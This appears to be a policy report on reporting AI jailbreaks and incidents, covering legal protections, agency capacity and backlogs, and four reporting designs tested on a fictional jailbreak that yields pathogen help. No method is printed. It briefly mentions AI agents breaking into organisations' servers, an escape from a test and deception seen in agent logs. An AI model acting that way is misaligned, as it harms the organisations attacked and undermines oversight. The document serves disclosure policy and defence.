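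CIRCIA, the US law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, bars lawsuits over filing a report, keeps reports out of evidence, and generally stops governments from regulating a company using information obtained solely through its report. The public records exemptions in California's and New York's AI incident laws protect secrets but do not stop a regulator from using the reports.

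An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (also abbreviated CISA, like the agency), covers voluntary reports. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats in the ways it sets out, including with the government through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security. It also exempts the information from public records requests and lets competitors share it without breaking antitrust law. Antitrust protection would help developers that want to warn each other about a jailbreak.

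But Congress wrote the act for threats to computer systems. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers fits the definition fairly well, and a jailbreak that unlocks hacking skills might too. A jailbreak that yields instructions for a biological weapon does not threaten computer systems, so the act probably does not cover it. A report sent only to Emil Michael's planned system at the Pentagon might also fall outside the protection from lawsuits, since it would not go through the Homeland Security process.

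The act's expiry date is another weakness. The act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026. A spending law in early 2026 then extended it to 30 September 2026. Information shared after that date is protected only if Congress has renewed the act again, which a company's lawyers would have to confirm before each filing.

The Super Intelligence Force's reported idea of limiting liability for 12 months has the same weakness. A developer deciding today whether to begin a long series of tests may not find anything serious until the protection has ended.

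## What the receiving agency must be able to do

Legal protection may persuade a company to file a report, but the report helps nobody until an official reads it and acts on it. Services Australia took five days to act on OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal. An agency has six jobs to do for each report:

- It must receive the report securely, which takes a protected channel, a way to check that the sender speaks for the company, and somebody on duty at night.
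- It must judge whether the problem is real and how serious it is. An analyst can buy one of Tarn's routers and test it. To check a jailbreak she needs access to the model, and to check help with a biological weapon she needs to know whether the instructions would work.
- It must match duplicates. Several makers may report the same flaw in a component they share, and several people may describe the same jailbreak in different words.
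- It must warn the people at risk without teaching attackers the method.
- It must follow up until the developer has fixed the problem or admitted that it can't.
- It must protect its store of unfixed flaws from thieves, because that store would be worth more to an attacker than any single report.

A duty officer can receive reports and pass on warnings, but judging the reports takes engineers and, for some AI reports, biologists or nuclear scientists.

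### ENISA's reporting platform

ENISA opened its reporting platform on 11 September 2026, the day the EU's duty to report exploited flaws began, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Companies had little chance to prepare, because ENISA published the web address only the day before, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026). Bitkom, a German industry association, complained that the late opening ruled out trial runs. Its survey of 1,003 German companies found that 29 per cent knew what the law meant for them. ENISA had tested the platform with national response teams and selected manufacturers, but everyone else would first use it when they had a flaw to report within 24 hours.

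To file a report, Tarn's representative logs in with a personal EU account, picks the Danish team from a list and fills in a form. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the Danish team then checks whether she represents Tarn, but that she may file up to 20 notifications before the check becomes mandatory. This lets a company register within minutes during an attack, but a prankster could also file false reports in Tarn's name until the Danish team noticed. If the representative picks the wrong country, the team there may invalidate the notification, and she has to file again.

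The platform's first release had no interface through which a company's own software could file, so somebody has to type in each notification. Dave's *CRA updates* (2026), a post on a mailing list about open-source regulation, quotes a subscriber who learned from ENISA that one would not be ready before 2027. The platform also takes no voluntary reports yet, so if Ana noticed an attack on Tarn's routers, or Tarn had a near miss, they would have to contact the Danish team directly. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026) notes that ENISA had asked for voluntary reporting in the initial version when it put out the tender, worth up to 11 million euros over four years.

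The platform's 72-hour counter shows the wrong deadline to companies that report early. It allows 48 hours from the early warning, when it should allow 72 hours from the moment the manufacturer became aware. If Tarn learned of the attack at noon on Day 33 and sent its early warning two hours later, the counter would show the next notification as overdue from 2 pm on Day 35, although the legal deadline is noon on Day 36. ENISA has said that it will correct this. If the platform fails, the agency tells manufacturers to wait until it returns. They may contact their national team in the meantime, but they must still file afterwards.

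ENISA described these limits in mid-October. According to its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page, the platform was upgraded to version 1.3 on 4 November and the manuals are still being revised, so some of the faults may be gone.

It is too early to judge how well the platform handles its load. ENISA's public pages don't include a count of the reports received, and the agency's first trend report is not due until September 2028. The narrow reporting trigger should keep the number manageable. The 11 million euros cover only the platform, not the work of the national teams, who have to judge the reports, decide whom to warn and check who is filing.

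### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

The United States has a longer record, through NIST's National Vulnerability Database. Each published software flaw receives a number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). NIST's analysts then add what companies need to decide which flaws to patch first, such as a severity score and the products affected. Because these flaws are already public, NIST does not have to keep them secret or follow up with the software makers. It has roughly one of the six jobs, judging the flaw, and it could not keep up with that work.

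NIST promised to clear the backlog of unprocessed flaws in its National Vulnerability Database by September 2024. The backlog instead grew from 13,000 in February 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025, according to The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*. In May 2026, the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* concluded that NIST's management "has not been sufficient to resolve the backlog" or to keep pace with new submissions.

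According to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*, the trouble began when NIST did not have a new company ready to supply its contract analysts, although it had known two years in advance that it would need one. CISA, which had helped to pay for the database, did not renew its funding in 2024, and the NIST division in charge was slow to ask for a replacement. The database did not have enough staff until late November 2024. NIST was also duplicating the work of a similar CISA programme, according to CyberScoop's *Federal audit reveals NIST’s NVD is plagued by poor planning and duplication*.

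More staff and faster work did not solve the problem. NIST processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but 48,171 were published that year, so its analysts fell about 6,000 further behind. Submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

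That month NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists the flaws that still get priority: those in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, those in software the federal government uses, and those in critical software such as operating systems and browsers. NIST marks everything else "Not Scheduled" and will no longer routinely process anything published before March 2026. Users can request an exception by email. In effect, NIST moved from a trigger like China's, which covers every flaw, towards a narrower one like the EU's, because it had enough staff only for the narrower one.

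Even that change may not be enough. A Cisco engineer forecast about 70,000 new flaws for all of 2026. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 18 November that the count had passed 100,000 that month. At its 2025 pace, NIST could have processed about 37,000 by then. An agency that had hired for the forecast would have needed about 50% more people, and hiring analysts takes months.

AI tools that find flaws in bulk explain part of the increase. Booth linked them to the growing number of product names that his analysts have to record, and a CVE programme board member has warned that AI-assisted reports are straining the programme. But submissions had more than tripled by the end of 2025, before Anthropic gave its partners the Mythos model, so the tools are adding to an existing problem. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August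 NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-powered research.

An agency's delays matter more as attackers speed up. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, counted 160 new flaws a day in its latest reporting year, 35 per cent more than the year before. It found that attackers first used a flaw an average of 25 days after it became known, down from 53, and only eight days in the second quarter of 2026, according to Presse Augsburg's *BSI-Bericht*. A severity score that arrives three weeks after publication is often too late to guide patching.

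CISA, which maintains the catalogue that NIST now relies on, has staffing problems of its own. It lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025, and it will soon have to receive CIRCIA reports from hundreds of thousands of organisations. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency in fiscal 2027, some $77 million (3 per cent) more than the year before. The proposal includes over $60 million to hire for critical positions. House Republicans want a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA from national laboratories, universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov, but Congress has passed neither proposal.

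### How many analysts a trigger needs

A simple calculation shows how the choice of trigger determines the size of the office:

analysts = (reports a week × hours per report) ÷ hours an analyst can spend on reports each week

The calculations below assume that an analyst has 30 hours a week for reports after meetings, training and leave. That figure and all the hours per report are invented, but two of the report counts have some basis in fact.

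The narrow trigger covers exploited software flaws, and CISA's catalogue gives a rough count of these. ComplexDiscovery reports 19 additions in the ten days to 4 September 2026, or about 13 a week. VulnCheck counted just under 900 exploited flaws in 2025, or about 17 a week. The middle trigger covers serious AI incidents and near misses. The company director who tallied disclosed incidents for TechRadar found roughly 30 in four months, or about two a week. Nobody knows how many near misses occur, so the example assumes 20 for each incident. The wide trigger covers every known jailbreak, and the example assumes that ten developers each learn of 200 a week.

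| Trigger | Reports a week | Hours per report (invented) | Hours a week | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited software flaws | 13 (from CISA's catalogue) | 20 | 260 | 9 |
| Serious AI incidents and near misses | 2 incidents (from disclosed cases) and 40 near misses (invented) | 60 for an incident, 6 for a near miss | 360 | 12 |
| Every known jailbreak | 2,000 (invented) | 3 | 6,000 | 200 |

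Each incident gets 60 hours because analysts have to read what the agent did. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, can miss a huge mistake along the way. Reviewing an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face would take far longer.

If an analyst costs $200,000 a year with equipment and overheads, also an invented figure, the narrow office would cost about $1.8 million a year, the middle one $2.4 million and the wide one $40 million. The inputs could easily be off by a factor of two. If every kind of report took twice as many hours, a state government could still afford the narrow and middle offices, but the wide one would cost more than most governments now spend on testing AI.

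Software could sort the jailbreaks first. Suppose a program assesses each report, an analyst spends six minutes confirming its verdict, and only one report in ten goes on to the full three hours. The weekly load would fall from 6,000 hours to 800, which 27 analysts could handle. But if one report in a thousand is dangerous and the sorting misses a tenth of those, the office would overlook a dangerous jailbreak about every five weeks. A sorting program built on a language model might also follow the jailbreak instead of its own instructions, because jailbreaks are written to make models misbehave.

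Even a small staff shortage can create a long backlog. If the middle office had ten analysts instead of twelve, it would do 300 hours of work a week and receive 360. After a year it would have 3,120 hours of unread reports, and a new report would wait more than ten weeks even though the developer had to submit it within 72 hours. An office can avoid this delay for the most serious reports by reading them first, as NIST now does, but someone still has to read every report at least briefly to identify them.

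Short deadlines also require staff at night. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or six people working 30 hours each. That makes little sense for a law like California's, under which years might pass between reports, unless the office shares its duty officers with another service.

### Who would read the AI reports

California has such a service in Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, which runs a warning centre day and night and coordinates fire crews, police and hospitals in disasters. It can alert a county within minutes of receiving a report, and it also houses the state's cybersecurity centre. But judging an AI incident takes people who can read an agent's logs and tell deception from a malfunction, as the Hugging Face case required, and SB 53 sets no minimum number of such staff. The office can review reports, including any from the public,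 and pass them on, but it cannot order a developer to do anything. From 2027 it must publish a yearly anonymised summary, which may be the first public count of AI incident reports anywhere.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, test a model or have independent experts test it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August it can also impose fines. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including engineers, lawyers and policy officials. They cover the whole Act, so only some deal with the most capable models. When lawyers dispute whether an escape from a test is reportable, the engineers may have to wait until the dispute is settled.

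The third candidate is the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). No law yet directs reports to it, but Representative Moran's bill would direct them to the Secretary of Commerce, and the centre belongs to NIST, which already invites voluntary reports of control incidents. The centre has shown more technical skill in public than the other two candidates. Its testers found the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, for example. It has no power over developers, who give it access voluntarily.

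| | Cal OES | EU AI Office | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and budget | A disaster agency; SB 53 sets no minimum for AI staff | More than 125 people in 2025 for the whole AI Act, within the Commission's budget | $10 million a year, no permanent director |
| Technical skill | Emergency response and some cybersecurity | Mixed: engineers, lawyers, policy officials | Testing the most capable models |
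| Powers over developers | None; only the Attorney General can sue | Can demand documents, test models, order withdrawal and impose fines | None; access is voluntary |
| Answers to | The governor of California | The European Commission | The Commerce Department and, informally, a White House office |

The centre's entire budget would pay for about 50 analysts at the invented price above. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts that budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

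### Who the centre answers to

In November the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. CNA's earlier *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays The Information, similarly describes a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

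The government had already tightened control over what the centre publishes. In June, officials including Cairncross told it to stop issuing public assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had also made it remove an announcement about work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the centre was still not publishing its research.

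Companies have a practical reason to care who sees their reports. Suppose Anthropic's testers find that a model helps with nerve agents more than they expected, but they are not sure how much. If they tell a technical office, they can expect questions about the test and perhaps a second measurement. If their report will also reach officials who decide on export controls and military contracts, Anthropic's lawyers will want to see it first and will probably remove the uncertain part. The office would then receive the report later, with less of the information it needs to judge the danger. Some officials believed that the April dismissal of the director, a former Anthropic researcher, stemmed from the administration's feud with the company. Whether or not they were right, Anthropic's staff know about that belief and have to take it into account.

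Officials could also favour companies. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. A company that expected this would report more freely, but the public would gain less from its reports. While the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether officials are using its findings against companies or hiding them to protect companies.

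The White House's approach has some advantages. Officials close to the president can get other agencies to act, and a centre with $10 million a year badly needs powerful backers. Some people interviewed by the Associated Press thought the move could bring it more prominence and possibly more money. A serious report also has to reach the White House sooner or later, because the Commerce Department does not decide by itself whether to warn power companies or alert the military. That is a reason to pass on urgent cases, but it doesn't require the people who judge the evidence to work for the people who will use it. A director with a fixed term could decide the centre's findings and send them to the White House.

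OpenAI had meanwhile pressed officials to preserve the centre's power and increase its funding. A company that expects to face government testers may well prefer skilled ones, so its support is better evidence of the centre's competence than of how frank OpenAI would be in a report it had to file.

The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill described by ExecutiveGov, would protect candour differently. It would set up a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could recommend changes but not enforce them, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. Companies would therefore have less to fear from its questions. But the board would investigate only major incidents, after they happened, so it could not replace an office that answers reports within hours.

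### Staff first or duty first

Many people who work with reporting systems would hire the analysts before requiring anyone to report. An agency that collects reports of unfixed flaws without reading them creates a target for thieves and protects nobody. Developers that get no response to their first few reports will also soon write only as much as the law requires. ENISA's launch gives this view some support, since a few months of open trials might have exposed the faulty counter and would have let companies practice.

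The opposite view is that the reporting duty has to come first, because legislators do not fund an office with nothing to do. ENISA's platform supports this view too. The Cyber Resilience Act set a deadline for the platform, and ENISA met it. CIRCIA made reporting wait for a detailed rule, and more than four years after Congress passed it, no company has had to file a report under it. On this view, the EU's platform is rough but has at least begun to collect reports, and a new version can fix its faults.

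An agency's funding does not automatically grow with its workload. Submissions to the National Vulnerability Database more than tripled in five years, yet its main outside funder stopped paying in 2024. The AI testing centre still had $10 million in November 2026, after AI agents broke into several organisations that summer. A legal duty seems to bring funding when the law names an office, a date and a task that the office cannot avoid, as the EU's law did. When the law leaves the task open-ended, the office can mark most of the work "Not Scheduled", as NIST did in April.

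The staffing example suggests that the answer to the dispute depends on what triggers the duty to report. An office of nine or twelve analysts is cheap enough to fund in the same law that creates the duty, and it could accept voluntary reports some months before the deadline takes effect. An office of 200 would take years to build, so a law that required reports of every known jailbreak from the start would create a backlog in its first week. Legislators could start with incidents and the most serious jailbreaks, and widen the duty only once the office has shown it can cope, for instance by answering nine reports in ten within a day for six months.

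Governments could also make developers pay for the agency that receives their reports. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's new AI office, already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. A fee per report would penalize companies for reporting, so the fee would have to be based on something else, such as revenue or the computing power used in training. The fees would give the agency money that does not depend on yearly appropriations, but they would also make it depend on the companies whose reports it has to judge.

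## Four reporting designs tested on one jailbreak

Legislators who want reports of AI flaws can choose from four broad designs, and each suits some flaws better than others. The designs are easiest to compare when applied to the same case.

### The case

Lena, an independent security researcher, and developers A, B and C are fictional, like Tarn. On Day 0, Lena finds a jailbreak that makes all three developers' models give detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. Only A accepts jailbreak reports, so she sends A the method that day. As far as anyone knows, nobody else has found it.

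A developer needs 14 days from receiving the method to build a filter, which cuts the method's success rate from 60 per cent to 3 per cent. More work does not bring the rate to zero. Somebody who makes thirty independent tries would still have about a 60 per cent chance of at least one success, though A might notice and close the account first. The method is therefore worth keeping secret even after Day 14.

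The four designs are:

- The 48-hour rule. A developer reports every flaw it learns of to the state within 48 hours, and nobody may publish a flaw before a fix exists. China's software regulation is the model.
- The incident rule. A developer reports only exploited flaws and serious incidents, in stages, to a civilian body. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the model.
- The developers' network. Companies voluntarily share flaws with one another, and a safe harbor protects researchers who report in good faith.
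- The investigating board. It receives confidential reports, looks for causes and publishes lessons, but cannot punish anyone.

The comparison assumes the following dates. Under the 48-hour rule, A files on Day 2 and the agency sends the method to B and C on Day 3. In the network, A sends it to them on Day 1. Lena reports to the board on Day 2. Where the law allows it, she publishes a warning without the method on Day 14, when A's filter is ready, and gives B and C the method on Day 15. Exposure is counted up to Day 30 in model-days, each of which is one model without a filter for one day.

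| | 48-hour rule | Incident rule | Developers' network | Investigating board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the method on Day 1 | Lena, A | Lena, A | Lena, A, B, C | Lena, A |
| Day 3 | Also B, C, the agency and any body it shares with | Lena, A | Lena, A, B, C | Also the board's staff |
| Day 14 | As on Day 3 | Lena, A; the public has a warning | As on Day 1; the public has a warning | As on Day 3; the public has a warning |
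| Day 30 | As on Day 3; the public knows nothing | Also B, C | As on Day 1 | Also B, C |
| Exposure in model-days | 48 | 72 | 44 | 72 |
| Who could misuse the report | Officials, spies, police, thieves | No official, because nobody files | Staff at the three companies | The board's staff, thieves |
| What Lena risks | Penalties for publishing; her name in a state file | A closed account or a lawsuit | Little, if the safe harbor covers outsiders | Little from the board, but A can still close her account |
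| What the agency must do | Read every flaw, judge the biology, warn B and C, guard the file | Nothing until somebody misuses the method | No agency, but somebody must run a secure channel | Protect the sender, choose cases, find causes, publish lessons |

### Every flaw to the state within 48 hours

The 48-hour rule keeps exposure low only because the agency acts within a day. If the agency takes *d* days to pass on the method, the total is 46 + 2*d* model-days. At five days, the time Services Australia took to act on the warning it received about the Medicare portal, the total is 56. At 13 days it is 72, and the rule protects users no better than a law under which nobody reports anything. If the agency has done nothing by Day 30, the total is 74, because Lena may not warn the public herself.

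The limit on publication suits this case badly because no full fix is coming, so she can never publish unless the law counts a partial filter as a fix. She could still write to B and C, but a developer must file a report within 48 hours of opening her message, so it has a reason not to open it. Meanwhile, every office that can read the filing would have the method, which would be most useful to an agency that couldn't find one itself.

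China's government is the only one known to run this design, and only for software. The nearest American proposals are the Super Intelligence Force's plan, which includes jailbreaks, and Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which would allow seven days to report. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that the bill lets the Commerce Department share reports with intelligence agencies and police where appropriate. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, backs the bill because the government "needs a reliable window" into models that are developing dangerous capabilities. This need is the strongest reason for telling the state early, because health authorities need far longer than 14 days to prepare for a new biological danger and can't start until they know about it.

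Developers have a recent reason to worry about what happens after a report. In June 2026, the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a jailbreak, and according to Anthropic, its letter gave no specific details of the concern. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department fully rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

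### Only exploited flaws and serious incidents

Under the incident rule, Lena's discovery does not have to be reported, so the government holds no dangerous file and needs no biologist. But B and C learn of the method only because Lena chooses to publish a warning. If she gives up, or A persuades her to stay quiet, both models are still vulnerable on Day 30.

The EU, California and New York have chosen versions of this design for AI. Its main sponsor in Congress is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In June he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft set a 15-day reporting deadline, which Obernolte's later FRONTIER Act cut to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

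Arnold and Llerena make the best case for the design. They argue that developers know far more than governments about what their systems do but may be reluctant to disclose serious events, and that a mandate compels them to. They also think current triggers are too narrow, and would ask which events are most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected events and failures of safeguards. Under that test, A might well have to report Lena's jailbreak, because it worked against three companies at once. To limit the burden, they would require only a simple notice at first where a full report would interfere with the repair, and would let companies anonymise and combine reports.

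### Sharing among developers

The developers' network produces the lowest exposure, at 44 model-days, and gives the method only to people who can block it. A version of this network exists in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws (such as jailbreaks), threats (such as who is trying to break in) and worrying capabilities in the most advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses, which include improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. A may therefore give Lena's method to B to help B build a filter, but B may not use it to make a better product.

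Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the agreement works. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and that this had helped make their models safer. It gave no figures for how many methods members had shared or how quickly methods pass between companies. Some months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) had called the details of implementation and use unclear.

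If C is outside the network, it waits for Lena's warning and the total rises from 44 to 58 model-days. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not one of the six, and neither is any Chinese developer. The Forum says it intends to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

The Forum's strongest argument is that companies share less when they fear that a regulator, a competitor or a court will use what they say. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a House subcommittee in June that building on existing channels would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Meserole also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies give the government voluntarily.

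Trust does not get a company to report if it prefers to keep quiet. A loses nothing in the short run by fixing its own model and leaving its rivals exposed. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal for reporting safety information, suggests a kind of bond that developers would pay before they join and get back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith.

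The Forum's agreement binds companies but does not protect Lena. In this design, her safe harbor would have to come from the developers' own policies or from a law. Without one, she might have been too afraid of losing her account to test the models, and the network would have had nothing to share.

### A board that investigates but cannot punish

The ROOT CAUSE Act shows how this design might look in the United States. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the House bill on 18 November 2026. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board at CISA that could recommend changes but not punish anyone. The board would publish its criteria for choosing cases and need a majority vote to open an investigation, and Congress would oversee it regularly. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the bill also includes rules on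 conflicts of interest, access to information and the protection of sensitive material.

Lena's jailbreak would probably not qualify, because the board would examine major cyber incidents and nobody has attacked anything. Help with a pathogen is not obviously a cyber matter either. A body that could take the case could usefully investigate why three companies' safeguards failed in the same way. If the cause were a weakness in a training technique that all three use, finding it would help more than three separate filters. But that work would take months, and in the first 30 days the board would do nothing for B and C unless its rules also required it to pass on urgent warnings. The table covers a board without that requirement.

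A rival bill, proposed in September by Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, goes further by creating an independent Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to one party (Johnson 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board could subpoena witnesses, so it could investigate a company unwilling to cooperate. It would also run a voluntary system for anonymised reports of near misses, open to individuals as well as organisations (ExecutiveGov, *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*). Lena could use such a system without giving her name to A or the police. However, the bill limits the system to cybersecurity events, so it too would need widening to cover her biological jailbreak.

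The best reason for the design is Markey's, that the public "cannot depend on companies with little incentive to disclose their failures". Outside investigators have no product to defend. The main worry is that such a board might not last. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined the Log4Shell case, did similar work until President Trump abolished it in January 2025, and ExecutiveGov reports that senators have since asked for its return. If Congress wrote the new board into law, it would be harder to abolish, though an administration could still leave its seats empty.

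Markey's party, the Democrats, won majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes Democrats who want new guardrails and Republicans who complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws. The ROOT CAUSE Act has a sponsor from each party, which may matter more than the majorities because Trump would have to sign any bill.

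### When the ranking changes

For Lena's jailbreak as described, the network ranks first if B and C belong to it. Second place depends on who reads the filings under the 48-hour rule. If a civilian office forwards the method within a day and lets Lena publish, the rule ranks second, because B and C would fix their models 12 days sooner than under the incident rule or the board. If the filings also go to police or intelligence agencies and Lena may not publish, as in China, the 12 days are not worth it and the rule ranks last.

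Now suppose that on Day 5 A's logs show a stranger using the same method and getting useful answers about the pathogen. A can close the account, but it can't find out who the person is or search a laboratory. The police can, so the incident rule becomes the best of the four. Under the EU's software deadlines, A would send an early warning by Day 6 and details of the account and the answers by Day 8. The authorities wouldn't need the method. The 48-hour rule moves up to second, because the agency already has a file on the jailbreak and could have asked all three companies on Day 3 to search their logs. The network is still useful, since the stranger may turn to B or C next, but it can't arrest anyone. The board can only study the case afterwards.

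The AI laws in force would not produce this result, because they require a report of such misuse only after it has caused serious harm. The FRONTIER Act would not either, since none of its triggers covers someone who quietly gets help with a weapon. Moran's bill might cover such misuse, because its list of reportable matters includes biological risks. For jailbreaks, then, the incident rule needs the software law's trigger, which requires only that someone has exploited the flaw.

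The order changes again if the flaw is a capability. Suppose A's own testers find that its next model, without a jailbreak, helps with the pathogen more than any public model. A has no method to send to B and C, and they have nothing to filter. A can delay the release, and the government can judge the danger and prepare. Early notice to the state now comes first, though it need not arrive within 48 hours. Moran's bill fits this case quite well, since a developer could file a first report and add to it later. Representative Gottheimer's bill would go further by having the NSA test the model. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, he thinks outside testing organisations are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

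| | Unused jailbreak | Jailbreak in use | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour rule | Second or last, depending on who reads the filings | Second | First, with a longer deadline |
| Incident rule | Third or last | First, if exploitation alone is a trigger | Last |
| Developers' network | First, if all three belong | Third | Second, as a warning that rivals' models may soon do the same |
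| Investigating board | Second or third | Last | Third |

### Where GovAI's recommendations fit

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposed seven changes to the existing laws. Kara notes that the public learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the developers and the companies their agents had broken into, rather than from mandatory reports. The EU received a notification about Hugging Face, but its rules don't require an independent investigation or regular sharing of the lessons with other developers.

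| GovAI's recommendation | Design it fits best | Effect in Lena's case |
|---|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Incident rule, with a wider trigger | A might have to report, depending on the definition |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Incident rule | None, because all three models are public |
| Investigate serious incidents and near misses independently | Investigating board | Could explain why three sets of safeguards failed together |
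| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Incident rule | None, because no agent acted by itself |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Incident rule, for the board's later use | Would show whether anyone used the method before Lena |
| Try out safe harbors for early, candid reports | Developers' network and investigating board | Would make it safer for A to tell others |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Incident rule for the checks, network for the lessons | B and C would get the method, and somebody would test the filters |

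None of the seven items on the brief's list calls for reporting every flaw, so the list does not strengthen the 48-hour rule. Four mainly strengthen the incident rule, which is unsurprising because the brief is about incident-reporting laws.

The recommendation on near misses is the most disputed, partly because the term is hard to apply. Lena's test produced dangerous text that only she and A saw, and lawyers would disagree about whether that was a near miss or a successful test. The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels. It argues that a broad duty makes serious reports harder to spot, and that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can create a duty to report.

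This last danger applies in Lena's case. If A tells B and C about the method and that counts as learning of a near miss, both rivals become legally obliged to report it, and next time they may ask A not to write. A law could avoid the problem by requiring only one report per method, from the first developer to learn of it. Under the voluntary reporting that the Forum prefers, however, a company can leave out the near misses that embarrass it most. Requiring a quarterly summary of near misses, in the anonymised and combined form that Arnold and Llerena suggest, would meet much of GovAI's aim without a flood of urgent filings.

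Following up on fixes requires a body with some power over developers. Suppose C's filter works on Day 29 and a new version of its model undoes it on Day 50. The network can't make C test the filter again, and the ROOT CAUSE board could only recommend a retest. A regulator under an incident rule could require C to repeat the test after each update and report the success rate, but only if the law had made the jailbreak reportable.
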